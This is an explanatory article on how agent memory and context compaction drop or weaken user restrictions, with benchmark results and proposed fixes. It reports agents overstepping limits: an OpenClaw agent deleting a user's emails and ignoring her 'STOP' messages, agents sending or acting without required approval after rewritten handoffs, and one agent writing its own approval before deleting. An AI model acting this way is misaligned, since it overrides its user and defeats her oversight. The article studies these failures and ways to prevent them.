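Suppose a user asks an agent to invite five speakers to a workshop and adds, "Do not send without my approval." She approves the first invitation and the agent sends it. The agent then compacts its history and hands the task to a second agent, which hands it to a third.

| Stage | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | "Do not send without my approval." | |
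| First summary | "User likes to check emails before they go out. She approved the invitation to the first speaker." | The prohibition has become a habit |
| Second summary | "Emails should be checked before sending. Invitation approved." | It no longer says who checks, or which invitation she approved |
| Third summary | "Invitations approved. Still to do: send the other four." | One approval covers five emails, and the restriction has gone |

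The third agent sends four emails that the user has never read.

Instructions and limits can weaken in four ways as agents pass them on. An agent may reword an order as advice, which the next agent can weigh against a deadline. It may leave out who has to give approval, so the next agent can count its own check as the approval. It may leave out what an earlier approval covered, so the old approval can pass for a current one. Or it may leave out a restriction entirely, so the next agent doesn't know it exists.

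### The emails OpenClaw deleted

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, let an OpenClaw agent work on her email. She had told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to," according to her account in Willison (2026). This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to Goldman (2026) in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent lost her instruction at that point. It started deleting emails in bulk and carried on after she wrote "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was working on.

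Goldman reports that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The cause is also uncertain, because compaction is Yue's own diagnosis. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply to someone who suspected that the agent still had instructions to be proactive. She said she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed some. Losing her first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later ones.

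### Testing the same failure

Wang and colleagues built an inbox of 460 emails and gave a similar instruction to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. When the agent's history passed 100,000 tokens, software compacted it using the compaction prompt from OpenClaw. The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times. Each time, the simulated user said a different phrase, such as "Keep going", but never approved a deletion.

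The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. Only five of the 20 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) that continued from those five summaries, and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

A larger test used 15 instructions, such as "don't open or read any file in the confidential folder". The researchers placed one instruction in the first user message of a long history and checked whether the summary still contained it. They used two compaction prompts, a general request for anything helpful and OpenClaw's prompt, which had a section for constraints and preferences.

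| Model and prompt | Agent using tools | Long research task | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, section for constraints | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, section for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

In the paper's main result, summaries kept 17% of instructions on average. That average includes two methods that don't write summaries and kept almost no instructions. Without them, it is about 23%. Results ranged from 0% to 98%. The chat histories were unusually disjointed, since each joined about 128 separate conversations.

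Instructions closer to the end of the history survived more often. With gpt-oss-120b and the section for constraints, summaries of tool-using sessions kept 36% of instructions from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. Users can make an instruction somewhat more likely to survive by calling it important or repeating it, though the benefit of repeating it levelled off at about 30 repetitions.

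To see how the loss affected behaviour, the researchers let gpt-oss-120b respond freely to requests covered by six of the instructions. After compaction, it complied in 31.8% of cases, barely more than the 27.8% when it had never received the instruction. It complied in 99.7% of cases when the software repeated the instruction after the summary, but in only 73.4% when it had the whole history and no compaction. This suggests that a model can also follow an instruction less reliably just because the instruction is far back in a long context.

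A lost instruction doesn't always lead to a violation. In 126 cases with restrictions taken from real software requests, no method kept more than 28.6% of the restrictions, but the model still chose the permitted option at least 80% of the time. The coding agents had been able to see those restrictions while they worked, so the model may have inferred what to do from their earlier work.

### Why personal rules suffer most

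*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested nine rules on seven models. Five were arbitrary company policies, such as sending no email outside the company or buying nothing above $100. The other four were safety norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

No model broke a rule that was still in view. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received the rules. The rate rose by 50 percentage points for company policies and 6 points for safety norms. The instruction "Do not send without my approval" belongs with the company policies, because sending an email is normally what a helpful agent should do.

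The violation rate reached 78% after four compactions. Chen forced the summaries to be very short, so ordinary compaction may cause fewer violations. Still, it seems clear that the agent broke rules because the summaries left them out. In 81 runs judged by three models, it never broke a rule that the summary kept, but it broke 40% of the rules that the summary omitted. The model writing the summary mattered more than the one acting on it. GLM-5.1 broke company policies in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

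### How "must" becomes "maybe"

A handoff note can mention a restriction but no longer present it as binding. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, using invented office tasks with no attacker. In one task, a reviewing agent notices that a vendor summary needs a security review before it can be shared externally. The handoff note describes the review as a formality that can follow later. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but sends the summary anyway.

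The researchers ran 1,296 such episodes with six model configurations. In every episode, the reviewer had correctly identified the restriction and nobody later granted the missing approval; only the handoff varied. The researchers counted a restriction as surviving if the note still made the action depend on resolving the problem.

| What happened to the restriction in the note | Episodes | Survived | Forbidden action followed |
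|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on intact (controls) | 336 | 100% | 0% |
| Shortened over several steps | 72 | 2.8% | 31.9% |
| Shortened in a format meant to preserve it | 72 | 72.2% | 0% |
| Fitted into an existing plan | 72 | 33.3% | 29.2% |
| Placed among repeated assurances of low risk | 72 | 23.6% | 33.3% |
| Approval left to the next agent | 120 | 23.3% | 60.8% |
| Replaced by an earlier approval or exception | 120 | 61.7% | 24.2% |

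Shortening the notes over several steps removed the most restrictions, but leaving approval to the next agent led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. An agent that reads nothing about approval may still choose a cautious option. One note that left approval to the next agent included an old memory entry that looked like authorisation and assigned nobody to check it, which gave the next agent a reason to go ahead.

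Notes also extended earlier approvals to cases those approvals didn't cover. One note applied a ticket's approval to a copy of that ticket and omitted that the approval wasn't transferable. Another presented an expired exception with a different scope as a precedent.

A separate test compared notes that had gone through different numbers of simulated summaries:

| Summaries | Restriction survived | Forbidden action followed |
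|---|---|---|
| One | 75% | 0% |
| Two | 0% | 54.2% |
| Three | 0% | 83.3% |
| Four | 0% | 79.2% |

The increase isn't due to repetition alone, because the versions with three and four summaries also stressed that everyone had agreed to deliver.

These figures show the effect each kind of rewording can have. They don't measure how often agents reword restrictions this way in practice, because the researchers built the pressure to reword into the tasks. The researchers also told the acting agent to treat the note as authoritative and any mere caveat as non-binding, so a more suspicious agent would do better. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never took the forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning took it in 58.3% of episodes.

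### Copying instructions word for word

The simplest fix is to keep standing instructions out of the summary and add them back unchanged after every compaction. When Chen did this, violations fell to 0% in all seven models, and each rule added only about 47 tokens. The agents didn't become overcautious either, completing 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary history.

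In that test, the rule had already been identified for the software, but in a real conversation the software has to find it. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a separate list. The list captured between 90% and 95% of instructions, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The model did worst on limits to what an agent may do, such as "don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", and missed about 12% of them. Telling the summarising model to preserve lasting instructions was much less effective, raising retention in chats to no more than 38%.

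Some products already protect part of this text. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent reloads the project's main instruction file from disk after compaction, but rules for particular folders return only when the agent next opens a matching file. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that Hermes-Agent keeps the first three messages of a session. This protects an instruction given at the start, but not one given an hour later. Yue's instruction began "Check this inbox too", which suggests she gave it partway through the session.

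A permanently stored instruction can also outlast its purpose. As described, the list that Wang and colleagues built only grows, and the model consults existing entries only to avoid duplicates. If a user says on Monday that she wants to approve every change, and on Tuesday, while clearing out old log files, tells the agent to stop asking, both instructions stay on the list. Tuesday's instruction is dangerous because the agent may apply it to everything, as agents did in the tests by Liang and colleagues. The list repeats it after every compaction, when a summary might have dropped it.

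### Naming the approver and an end date

Sun and colleagues describe a restriction by four things: whether to stop, what condition is unmet, who can resolve it and what the agent may do meanwhile. They added these to damaged handoffs one at a time, with 64 episodes for each version:

| Added to the handoff | Forbidden action followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| The unmet condition | 73.4% |
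| The person or role that can approve | 21.9% |
| A permitted alternative | 10.9% |
| An explicit stop | 0% |
| All four | 0% |

Naming the approver helps a lot, but an explicit instruction to stop helps more. In a second test, adding everything except the approver also brought forbidden actions down to 0%. The note should still name the approver, because an agent that stops without knowing whom to ask may wait indefinitely or ask another agent.

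The researchers didn't test end dates. The argument for them is that an approval fits the circumstances in which someone gives it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how an approval can go stale when the task ends, the user changes her instructions or the material becomes more sensitive. An end date only partly solves this, because a permission can outlast its task or expire halfway through it. The paper therefore recommends also tracking the task's state and the number of uses. For the workshop, the entry might read "User approved the invitation to the first speaker on 3 March, for one send."

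Permissions and prohibitions should expire under different rules, because an agent that loses a permission too early asks an unnecessary question, while one that loses a prohibition too early may send something the user wanted to stop. A cautious system would let permissions lapse by default and keep each prohibition until the user withdraws it or its task is over, even though some prohibitions will last longer than needed and cause unnecessary questions.

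### Asking again before acting

An agent can also check its authority just before it acts, regardless of what is in the handoff. Sun and colleagues gave agents 64 damaged handoffs, which led to forbidden actions in 85.2% of runs. Prompting the agents to check for visible authorisation reduced this to 1.6%, and instructing them to request human approval reduced it to 0%. The handoffs remained damaged, so another agent that used them without the check would face the same risk. Every task lacked the required approval, so an agent that always refused would have scored perfectly, and the test can't show how often the check would delay legitimate work.

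Reminding the model of a limit is less reliable than enforcing it in software. In the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the instruction was repeated after compaction. In one session, it wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and deleted emails at the same time. The delete tool did not require separate confirmation. If the software had held each deletion until the user clicked a button, the wording of the summary would not have mattered.

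Approval prompts interrupt users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that users had approved actions automatically in 80 of them, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't make clear what the user was approving. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that people also pay less attention to repeated warnings. Experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them may be replacing routine approvals with closer supervision.

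A rough rule is that a prompt is worth showing when

a × q × h > k

Here a is the chance that the user reads the prompt properly, q is the chance that she would refuse, h is the harm a refusal would prevent and k is the harm of interrupting her. Suppose an interruption does 1 unit of harm, a wrongly sent email does 500, and she would refuse 2% of the time. If she reads every prompt, asking prevents an average of 10 units of harm. If she sees so many prompts that she reads only one in twenty, asking prevents an average of 0.5 units, which is less than the harm of the interruption. Each trivial prompt therefore makes the important ones less useful.

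This favours asking the user before actions that are hard to undo and going ahead with the rest. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests stronger warnings or extra confirmation for irreversible actions. It also cautions that a user may keep approving out of fatigue or habit, so an agent shouldn't infer from twenty quick approvals that the user no longer wants to be asked. A refusal can also be ambiguous, which matters because agents often look for another way to reach the same goal. If the user rejects an email to a speaker because she doesn't want to invite him, the agent needs to record that reason, or it may send him a calendar invitation instead.

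## Finding which step of memory failed

When an agent sends an email without the approval its user told it to get, any of three steps may have failed. The system may never have saved the instruction, the search may have missed it, or the model may have read it and sent the email anyway. The agent would fail a benchmark in all three cases, but each needs a different fix. Improving the search won't help if the instruction was never saved, and rewording the saved instruction won't help if the search never returns it.

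### Replacing one step at a time

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, locate the fault by swapping parts of the memory system for perfect versions. Their benchmark, AgingBench, came out in May 2026, and they have since revised it and tested newer models. It asks the same questions under three conditions:

1. In normal running, the agent writes its own notes, searches them and answers.
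2. With perfect retrieval, the search returns every stored note that contains the right answer or a competing one, whatever the agent searched for.
3. With perfect notes and retrieval, the agent receives the original messages that contain those answers.

If the question asks for the user's library number, a competing answer might be her uncle's. The agent gets both numbers with no hint about which is right, so it still has to read carefully. Subtracting the scores P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub> and P<sub>3</sub> gives the loss at each step:

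retrieval loss = P<sub>2</sub> − P<sub>1</sub>

writing loss = P<sub>3</sub> − P<sub>2</sub>

use loss = 100 − P<sub>3</sub>

Suppose an agent scores 60 out of 100 normally, 75 with perfect retrieval, and 90 with both perfect retrieval and perfect notes. It loses 15 points to errors in retrieval, 15 to errors in writing the notes, and the remaining 10 to errors in using them.

These figures don't predict what each repair would gain on its own. Sometimes a note is missing, and the search would have overlooked it even if it had been written. Perfect retrieval can't fix that error, so the subtraction counts it under writing. A developer who improved only the note-taking might therefore recover fewer than 15 points. Zhu and colleagues treat the results as a guide to which step needs repair, not as an exact breakdown of the errors.

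A developer can use the same method on a single complaint. She pastes the relevant stored notes into the prompt and asks the question again. If the answer is now right, the search was at fault. If it is still wrong, she pastes in the user's original messages. If that corrects the answer, the notes were bad; otherwise, the model can't use the information it was given. The second check is possible only if the system has kept those messages.

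### A history with known answers

AgingBench generates its conversations from a graph of facts, so the right answer is known at every point. Some links in the graph show that one fact replaces another, as when the user moves to a new coworking space. Others show that one fact depends on another. To name the city where the maker of the user's budget app is based, for example, the agent needs the app, the maker and the city, which the user mentions in different sessions. The graph also contains competing facts about other people. Software compares each reply with the graph, so no model has to judge the replies.

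The main tests cover 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens, with questions at ten points from session 8 onwards. At session 30, a different model takes over writing the memory, which the paper calls a lifecycle event, while the model that answers questions stays the same. A second run without the change shows how many facts were lost because of the switch.

### Six systems with the same wrong answer

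In one history, the user's budget app is PennyTrack, which works with ZephyrBank. Alex, someone she knows, uses CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. After 50 sessions, the researchers asked seven memory systems which bank her app works with, and six wrongly answered StarlingBank.

Three of the six gave the right answer once they had perfect retrieval. One of these was a plain search of the original messages, which had returned "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" but not the message identifying "it" as Alex's app. The results also included the right bank, so a developer who checked only for that would have blamed the model, even though the search had left out context the model needed.

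The other three needed the original messages. Mem0 had stored 373 items, including the names of both apps, but none linked ZephyrBank to PennyTrack. The sentence about StarlingBank was stored without its subject. The paper's results show errors at only two stages, retrieval and writing, although the paper describes this as one error at three stages.

The seventh system, a notebook that the model edits after each session, recorded which app belonged to whom and answered correctly. The researchers had instructed the model to record other people's things only as belonging to those people, while Mem0 and the other published systems ran with their own instructions. This may have given the notebook an advantage on a test with many of other people's apps and library numbers.

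### Where the systems lost information

The table shows some of the losses by session 50, with GPT-6 Luna both maintaining the memory and answering:

| Memory system | Facts no longer in memory | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the original messages | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 18 points | 35% |
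| Notebook edited by the model | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Running summary of older sessions | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

A system that keeps everything can still give the wrong answer, because similar and outdated facts crowd the search results. The running summary kept up with changes but lost nearly all the facts that the user mentioned once and never changed. Part of that loss occurred because the test limited the summary to about 2% of the length of the text it replaced.

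Zhu and colleagues conclude that no system is best on every measure. But the notebook came close with Claude Haiku 5.5. It lost 1% of facts, its accuracy on stored facts fell by 3 points, and it gave another version of 4% of changed facts.

When GPT-6 Luna received only the relevant original messages, it got at most 3% of questions wrong. When the researchers mixed those messages into the model's usual context, the error rate rose to 20% with Mem0's memory and 14% with the running summary, but stayed at 2% with the plain search. The use loss measured in the third condition can therefore be too low, because in practice the model has to pick out the evidence from everything else in its context window.

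Changing the model that maintains the memory had little effect on systems that store separate items, but it affected memories that a model rewrites more. After GPT-4o-mini took over a notebook from GPT-6 Luna, the notebook kept 18 percentage points fewer of its facts than without the switch, though this varied widely between histories. Switching to a newer model can also lose facts. When Haiku 5.5 took over a running summary from Haiku 4.5, the loss was 64 points.

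The first version of the study tested a harsher event, in which the software deleted the conversation history and left only the compacted notes. The project page for *Your Agents Are Aging Too* reports that performance then fell 67% and did not recover. The page also shows that an overall score is little help in finding which step failed. Failure rates for three models in three scenarios ranged from about 60% to 82%, but most of the loss came from the use step in one scenario and the writing step in another. In the third, the main source of loss depended on the model.

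### Running the same agent without memory

An agent with memory can also perform worse than one without it. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by running agents with and without access to what they saved in earlier tasks, while keeping the prompt, tools and scoring the same. The software clears the context window between tasks.

The benchmark has 204 tasks in 26 scenarios. They cover remembering facts, repeating a procedure, consulting stored information at the right moment and replacing outdated information. The researchers tested seven models with Hermes-Agent, and memory raised every model's score by between 0.13 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 gained the most, rising from 0.51 to 0.75.

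The agent software mattered too. These are the changes in score from switching memory on, all with the model MiniMax-M2.7:

| Agent | Remembering facts | Replacing outdated information | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-Agent | +0.26 | +0.12 | +0.13 |
| nanobot | +0.06 | +0.37 | +0.13 |
| ZeroClaw | +0.29 | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| Agent-Zero | −0.27 | −0.13 | −0.08 |

Agent-Zero did better with its memory switched off. Hermes-Agent and nanobot had the same overall gain, but Hermes-Agent was much better at remembering facts and nanobot at replacing them.

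Xue and colleagues also examined logs and saved files to see whether each agent had stored, read and updated information as intended. Hermes-Agent scored 0.64 on this measure and nanobot 0.57. The score can't be used to prove that a saved note caused a success, and it may be too low for an agent that keeps information in a sensible but unexpected place. The researchers suggest deleting or altering a note and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

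The gap between the scores with and without memory can be misleading on its own. The researchers' improved agent, Hermes+, raised the average gap from 0.13 to 0.15, less than the normal variation between runs. Its score with memory stayed at 0.66, so the gap widened only because it did worse without memory. One component widened the gap to 0.17 while the score with memory fell to 0.55. A buyer should therefore ask for both scores as well as the difference.

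### Good recall and poor handling of change

The best-known memory benchmarks mainly test recall. Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* describes LoCoMo as 1,540 questions about long conversations, some of which require combining facts or working out when something happened. LongMemEval has 500 questions of six kinds, one of which concerns updated information. According to *STALE*, LoCoMo doesn't test changes in a user's situation, and LongMemEval tests only explicit contradictions.

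LoCoMo's conversations are also short enough to fit easily in a modern context window, so a model could take this test without a memory system. Zhu and colleagues put the average at about 9,000 tokens, while Mem0 gives about 26,000 for a full conversation.

Mem0 reports scores of 92.5 on LoCoMo and 94.4 on LongMemEval, but it scored 8.3% on *STALE*, which tests changes that users never announce. The tasks are very different, and so are the versions of Mem0. The high scores come from an algorithm that Mem0 released in April 2026, while *STALE* cites the company's 2025 paper.

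*STALE* also ran Mem0 with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that scored only 8.7% without a memory system. Mem0 would probably have scored higher with a stronger model. But GPT-4o-mini reached 68.0% with another memory system, CUPMEM, so the model can't account for all of Mem0's low score. However, the same researchers designed both CUPMEM and the test.

AgingBench gives a better idea of how much the model matters, because it ran the same release of Mem0 with several models. Mem0 gave the wrong version of 87% of changed facts with GPT-4o-mini, 35% with GPT-6 Luna and 22% with Haiku 5.5. Users in this test state each change outright, but a changing fact goes through 24 versions in 50 sessions, far more than most real preferences do.

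A system can have a high average score on a single benchmark and still do badly on questions about facts that have changed. A score of 94.4% on 500 questions means 28 wrong answers. If a sixth of the questions were about changed facts and all 28 errors were among them, the system would get about a third of those questions wrong.

Evidence from vendors also needs checking. Mem0's comparison with its competitors lists a LoCoMo score of 52.9 for OpenAI's memory, next to a leftover note to confirm the source before publishing. Mem0's *Agent Memory Staleness* promotes a feature that ranks recent memories higher. Its evidence is a test in which the correct memory ranked first in three of four cases.

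### What to ask of a memory benchmark

Mem0 warns that two laboratories can get very different scores for the same system, because they use different models, retrieve different numbers of memories or grade more leniently. It has published its evaluation code, which lets a buyer repeat the test on her own data. Useful questions for any vendor include:

- Which version of the memory system was this, which model wrote the answers, and how many memories did each search return?
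- What did the same model score with no memory, and with the full history in its context window?
- Does the score count correct answers, or only whether the right memory came back? Mem0 notes that the second kind of score is systematically higher.
- How did the system do on changed facts alone, including changes the user only implied?
- Did the agent have to use its memory in a task, or only answer questions about it?

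Memory systems find a fact more easily when the user asks for it directly. Zhu and colleagues found that agents did worse when a task depended on the remembered fact without asking for it, such as writing an email to the user's current nutritionist. Most of the failed replies looked complete but left out a name or used the wrong one, and only a minority asked the user.

### What short tests miss

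A test that ends early can choose the wrong system. These are the approximate shares of unchanged facts that GPT-6 Luna recalled in AgingBench:

| Memory system | Session 8 | Session 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 100% | 94% |
| Search of the original messages | 99% | 62% |
| Notebook edited by the model | 90% | 87% |
| Running summary of older sessions | 49% | 2% |

At session 8 the search looks better than the notebook, and by session 50 it is 25 points behind.

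Longer histories also cause errors when a model has the whole history in its context. Over 200 sessions, GPT-6 Luna read the full history and had to count the versions of a fact. It was right 92% of the time with six versions and 6% with 30, though it could still name the current version 83% of the time. An assistant might therefore know a user's current medication but not how often her doctor has changed it. Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping such counts in a structured form and updating them as changes arrive, because neither search nor a longer context supplies them reliably.

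Fifty simulated sessions don't reproduce months of use. AgingBench packs 200 sessions' worth of competing facts into its 50-session histories, so the decline it measures may be faster than a real user would see. PAST-Bench runs each scenario separately, with about eight tasks in each, so memories from one part of a user's life can't interfere with memories from another. Neither benchmark measures what happens when a user goes silent for six weeks and returns with a new job. A developer could learn more about that by asking a live system the same questions every month and after every model upgrade, and updating the expected answers as users' circumstances change.

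## Keeping memory current with dates, expiry and replacement

Memory systems use several methods to keep entries current. Some need only an entry's age or a date written in it, which is enough to detect that a birthday has passed. Dates can't reveal other changes, such as a new job, so other methods use a model to work out what a new remark implies about older entries.

### Ranking recent entries higher

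The simplest method counts age against an entry during a search. *Generative Agents* (2023), which gave memories to the characters in a sandbox game, ranks each memory by a weighted sum:

score = α<sub>recency</sub> · recency + α<sub>importance</sub> · importance + α<sub>relevance</sub> · relevance

Recency is 0.995<sup>h</sup>, where h is the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory. It falls to 0.89 after a day, 0.43 after a week and 0.03 after a month. A language model assigns importance as a whole number, and relevance measures how closely the memory relates to the current situation. The software rescales all three so that the lowest value in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The weights α set how much each score counts.

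Suppose a user told her assistant in January that she is allergic to peanuts, and has not asked for a recipe since. In July she asks for a quick Thai dinner. With equal weights, and invented figures for importance and relevance, the scores might be:

| Entry | Last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User made a Thai curry | Yesterday | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.10 |
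| User wants quick meals this week | Two days ago | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 2.09 |
| User bought a wok | Three days ago | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.64 |
| User is allergic to peanuts | Six months ago | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| User's printer needs ink | Four days ago | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

If the software retrieves three entries, it leaves out the allergy, and the model may well suggest satay. Without the recency term, the allergy would have ranked first.

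Measuring an entry's age from its last retrieval, rather than from the day it was written, protects old facts that come up often. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a design for agent memory, measures age this way for that reason. But this method also protects stale entries. Each time the user with the broken leg asks about her commute, the search retrieves the entry about cycling and makes it look fresh again.

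*FadeMem* (2026) has a rule that weakens an old entry only when a newer one contradicts it. The software multiplies the old entry's strength by

exp(−ρ · g)

where g is the gap in age between the two entries, as a share of a fixed number of days and capped at 1, and ρ sets how strong the effect is. This rule leaves the allergy alone. It handles quick corrections badly, though. If a user gives the wrong flight number and corrects it an hour later, g is close to zero and the wrong number keeps nearly all its strength.

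### Rechecking by kind of fact

A system can also set an expiry time for each memory. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city traffic, does this for its agents' memories and lets important ones last longer. For facts about a user, importance is a poor guide to how long something stays true. A hospital appointment is important but over in a day, while a user's birthplace never changes, even though it rarely matters.

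It makes more sense to go by how often facts of that kind change. If they change at a constant rate λ, the probability that an entry is still true after time t is

P(still true) = e<sup>−λt</sup>

and such facts last 1/λ on average. A system that wants to recheck an entry once this probability has fallen to p should do so at

t = −ln(p) / λ

For p = 0.9, −ln(p) is about 0.105, so the recheck comes after roughly a tenth of the average lifetime. The lifetimes in this table are illustrative:

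| Kind of fact | Average lifetime | Recheck at p = 0.9 | Recheck at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home address | 8 years | 10 months | 5.5 years |
| Job | 4 years | 5 months | 2.8 years |
| Small project | 1 month | 3 days | 3 weeks |

The right value of p depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The break-even probability for writing an entry, c / (b + c), also applies to using one. If a wrong address does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, as it might when sending a parcel, p should be 0.9. For suggesting a nearby café, 0.5 may be enough.

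The formula assumes that a change is equally likely at any moment, which is wrong for anything with a known end. A project due on Friday is almost certainly still current on Thursday and probably over by Monday, so the system should use the deadline instead. An average rate also doesn't account for differences between people. A student may move every year and a homeowner once in twenty years, so a system that used one rate for both would check too late on the student and too often on the homeowner.

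An ordinary remark can replace a recheck. If the user mentions that the lift in her building is broken again, she probably still lives there, and the assistant can push back the recheck date for her address. An entry that reaches its recheck date is only doubtful. Deleting a peanut allergy because nobody had confirmed it for two years would be a foolish risk.

### Storing when a fact held and when the system learned it

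Many systems put a single date on each entry. *Time and Space* (2026) points out that the time stamps in *Generative Agents* apply to the memory itself and don't give the period in which the fact is true. An entry dated 10 January that reads "User lives in Seattle" could describe someone who moved there that week or ten years earlier.

Bitemporal storage, an idea from database design, records two periods for every entry. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) defines valid time as the period in which the fact was true in the world, and transaction time as the period in which the database held that version as current. An empty end date means the period is still running. When something changes, the software closes the old version and adds a new one, without physically removing anything. According to the survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), Graphiti,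 the software behind the memory service Zep, also keeps both timelines.

Suppose the user moves to Portland on 1 June and mentions it on 20 June. A full bitemporal store would then contain three versions:

| Version | When the fact held | When the store held this version |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Seattle | From 10 January, no end date | 10 January to 20 June |
| Lives in Seattle | 10 January to 1 June | Since 20 June |
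| Lives in Portland | From 1 June, no end date | Since 20 June |

The table shows that she lived in Portland on 10 June, and its top row shows why her assistant sent a parcel to Seattle that day.

The two periods are accurate only if the dates used to set them are accurate. The bitemporal store typically takes the start of valid time from the date of the conversation, and *ElephantBroker* ends an old fact when the new one enters the store. Unless a model infers from the conversation that the move happened on 1 June, both would record that she lived in Seattle until the 20th, and the second date would add no information to the first.

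Valid time is most useful when the end is known in advance. If the note about physiotherapy had carried the end date of 31 May, a search in June could have left it out without anyone reporting the change or a model detecting it. *ElephantBroker* can filter its searches this way, keeping only facts whose valid period has started and not yet ended.

The extra fields do little for changes that nobody dates or announces. Zep, using GPT-4o-mini, scored 6.0% on *STALE*, lower than GPT-4o-mini without any memory system. Marking a fact as ended helps only if the search takes the mark into account, and Murshed found that Graphiti's default search did not.

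### ChatGPT's change of tense

In the version of dreaming that OpenAI released in June 2026, the background process rewrites an entry once its date has passed. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The trip stays in memory, but ChatGPT should no longer treat it as a plan or as the user's present location.

In one of the company's examples of an error this should prevent, a user at home in California asks for takeaway that is still open tonight. With a stale memory, ChatGPT answers that it is 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and suggests places there that are open all night. With the new system, it suggests restaurants near the user's home.

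OpenAI reports "a substantial lift" on its own test of questions whose right answer depends on the passage of time. It also says that serving dreaming to free users now takes about a fifth as much computing as before, which makes this kind of upkeep practical to offer them.

A date that has passed doesn't prove that the event took place. If the user's employer cancelled the trip and she never mentioned it, "You went to Singapore" would be a new false statement, introduced by the process meant to keep memory accurate. "You planned to go to Singapore in July 2026" would be safer. Dreaming is also a form of consolidation, so the risks of repeated rewriting apply to it. OpenAI doesn't report how often dreaming introduces errors.

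### Replacing an entry without deleting it

When a user reports a change, Mem0's published algorithm deletes the old entry. A system that uses supersession instead keeps the old entry as history, but marks it as replaced, links it to the new entry and stops using it to answer questions about the present.

Keeping the old entry makes mistakes reversible. If the system wrongly concludes from a holiday that the user has moved, it can restore her old address. It can also answer questions about the past, such as who her previous dentist was. But the old entry has to stay out of ordinary search results, because it can mislead a model even when the current entry also appears. Poikarayil and colleagues recommend that systems retire outdated statements or mark them inactive while preserving their provenance.

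Memory systems differ in when they decide which version of a fact is current. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists several, including MemStrata, which applies a fixed replacement rule to a bitemporal ledger, and TOKI, which moves overridden facts to an audit record. APEX-MEM keeps every version and decides which is current only when a question arrives. Waiting avoids discarding the right version early, but the model has to make the same decision correctly each time a question depends on that fact.

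Sometimes a new entry contradicts an old one and nothing shows which is right. *MoM* (2026), short for Memory of Memory, tested this with 140 cases in which two reports put the same object in different places. Neither report looked newer or more reliable, and a later check settled where the object was. The paper's system stored both reports and marked them as contested. When asked before the check, it always mentioned the conflict. After the check, it gave the right answer 97.9% of the time.

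A store that always accepts the latest report would have given one confident answer and been right about half the time. Graphiti kept both reports valid in only 10.7% of cases and was right 39.3% of the time after the check. A store of the unprocessed reports detected the conflict in 96.4% of cases, but its accuracy after the check was 57.1% because the model had to reassess all the reports for each question. The system's own developers reported these results, on a task designed to show its strength.

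### Letting code pick the newest version

If every version of a fact carries a date or a number, choosing the newest is a job for a line of code. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested this on numbered statements of the kind that Poikarayil and colleagues used, where a higher number means a newer fact. Their procedure is:

1. A keyword search retrieves ten statements.
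2. A model lists every statement that is about the right person or thing and the right relation, without choosing between them.
3. Code returns the answer attached to the highest number.

An earlier version of the paper had the title *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*. The results have since turned out to support a different lesson. These are the scores with GPT-4o-mini, on 100 questions at each of four lengths:

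| Method | Average | Longest list (262,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly from the ten statements | 67.2% | 61% |
| The model lists the matches, then picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| The model lists the matches, then code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

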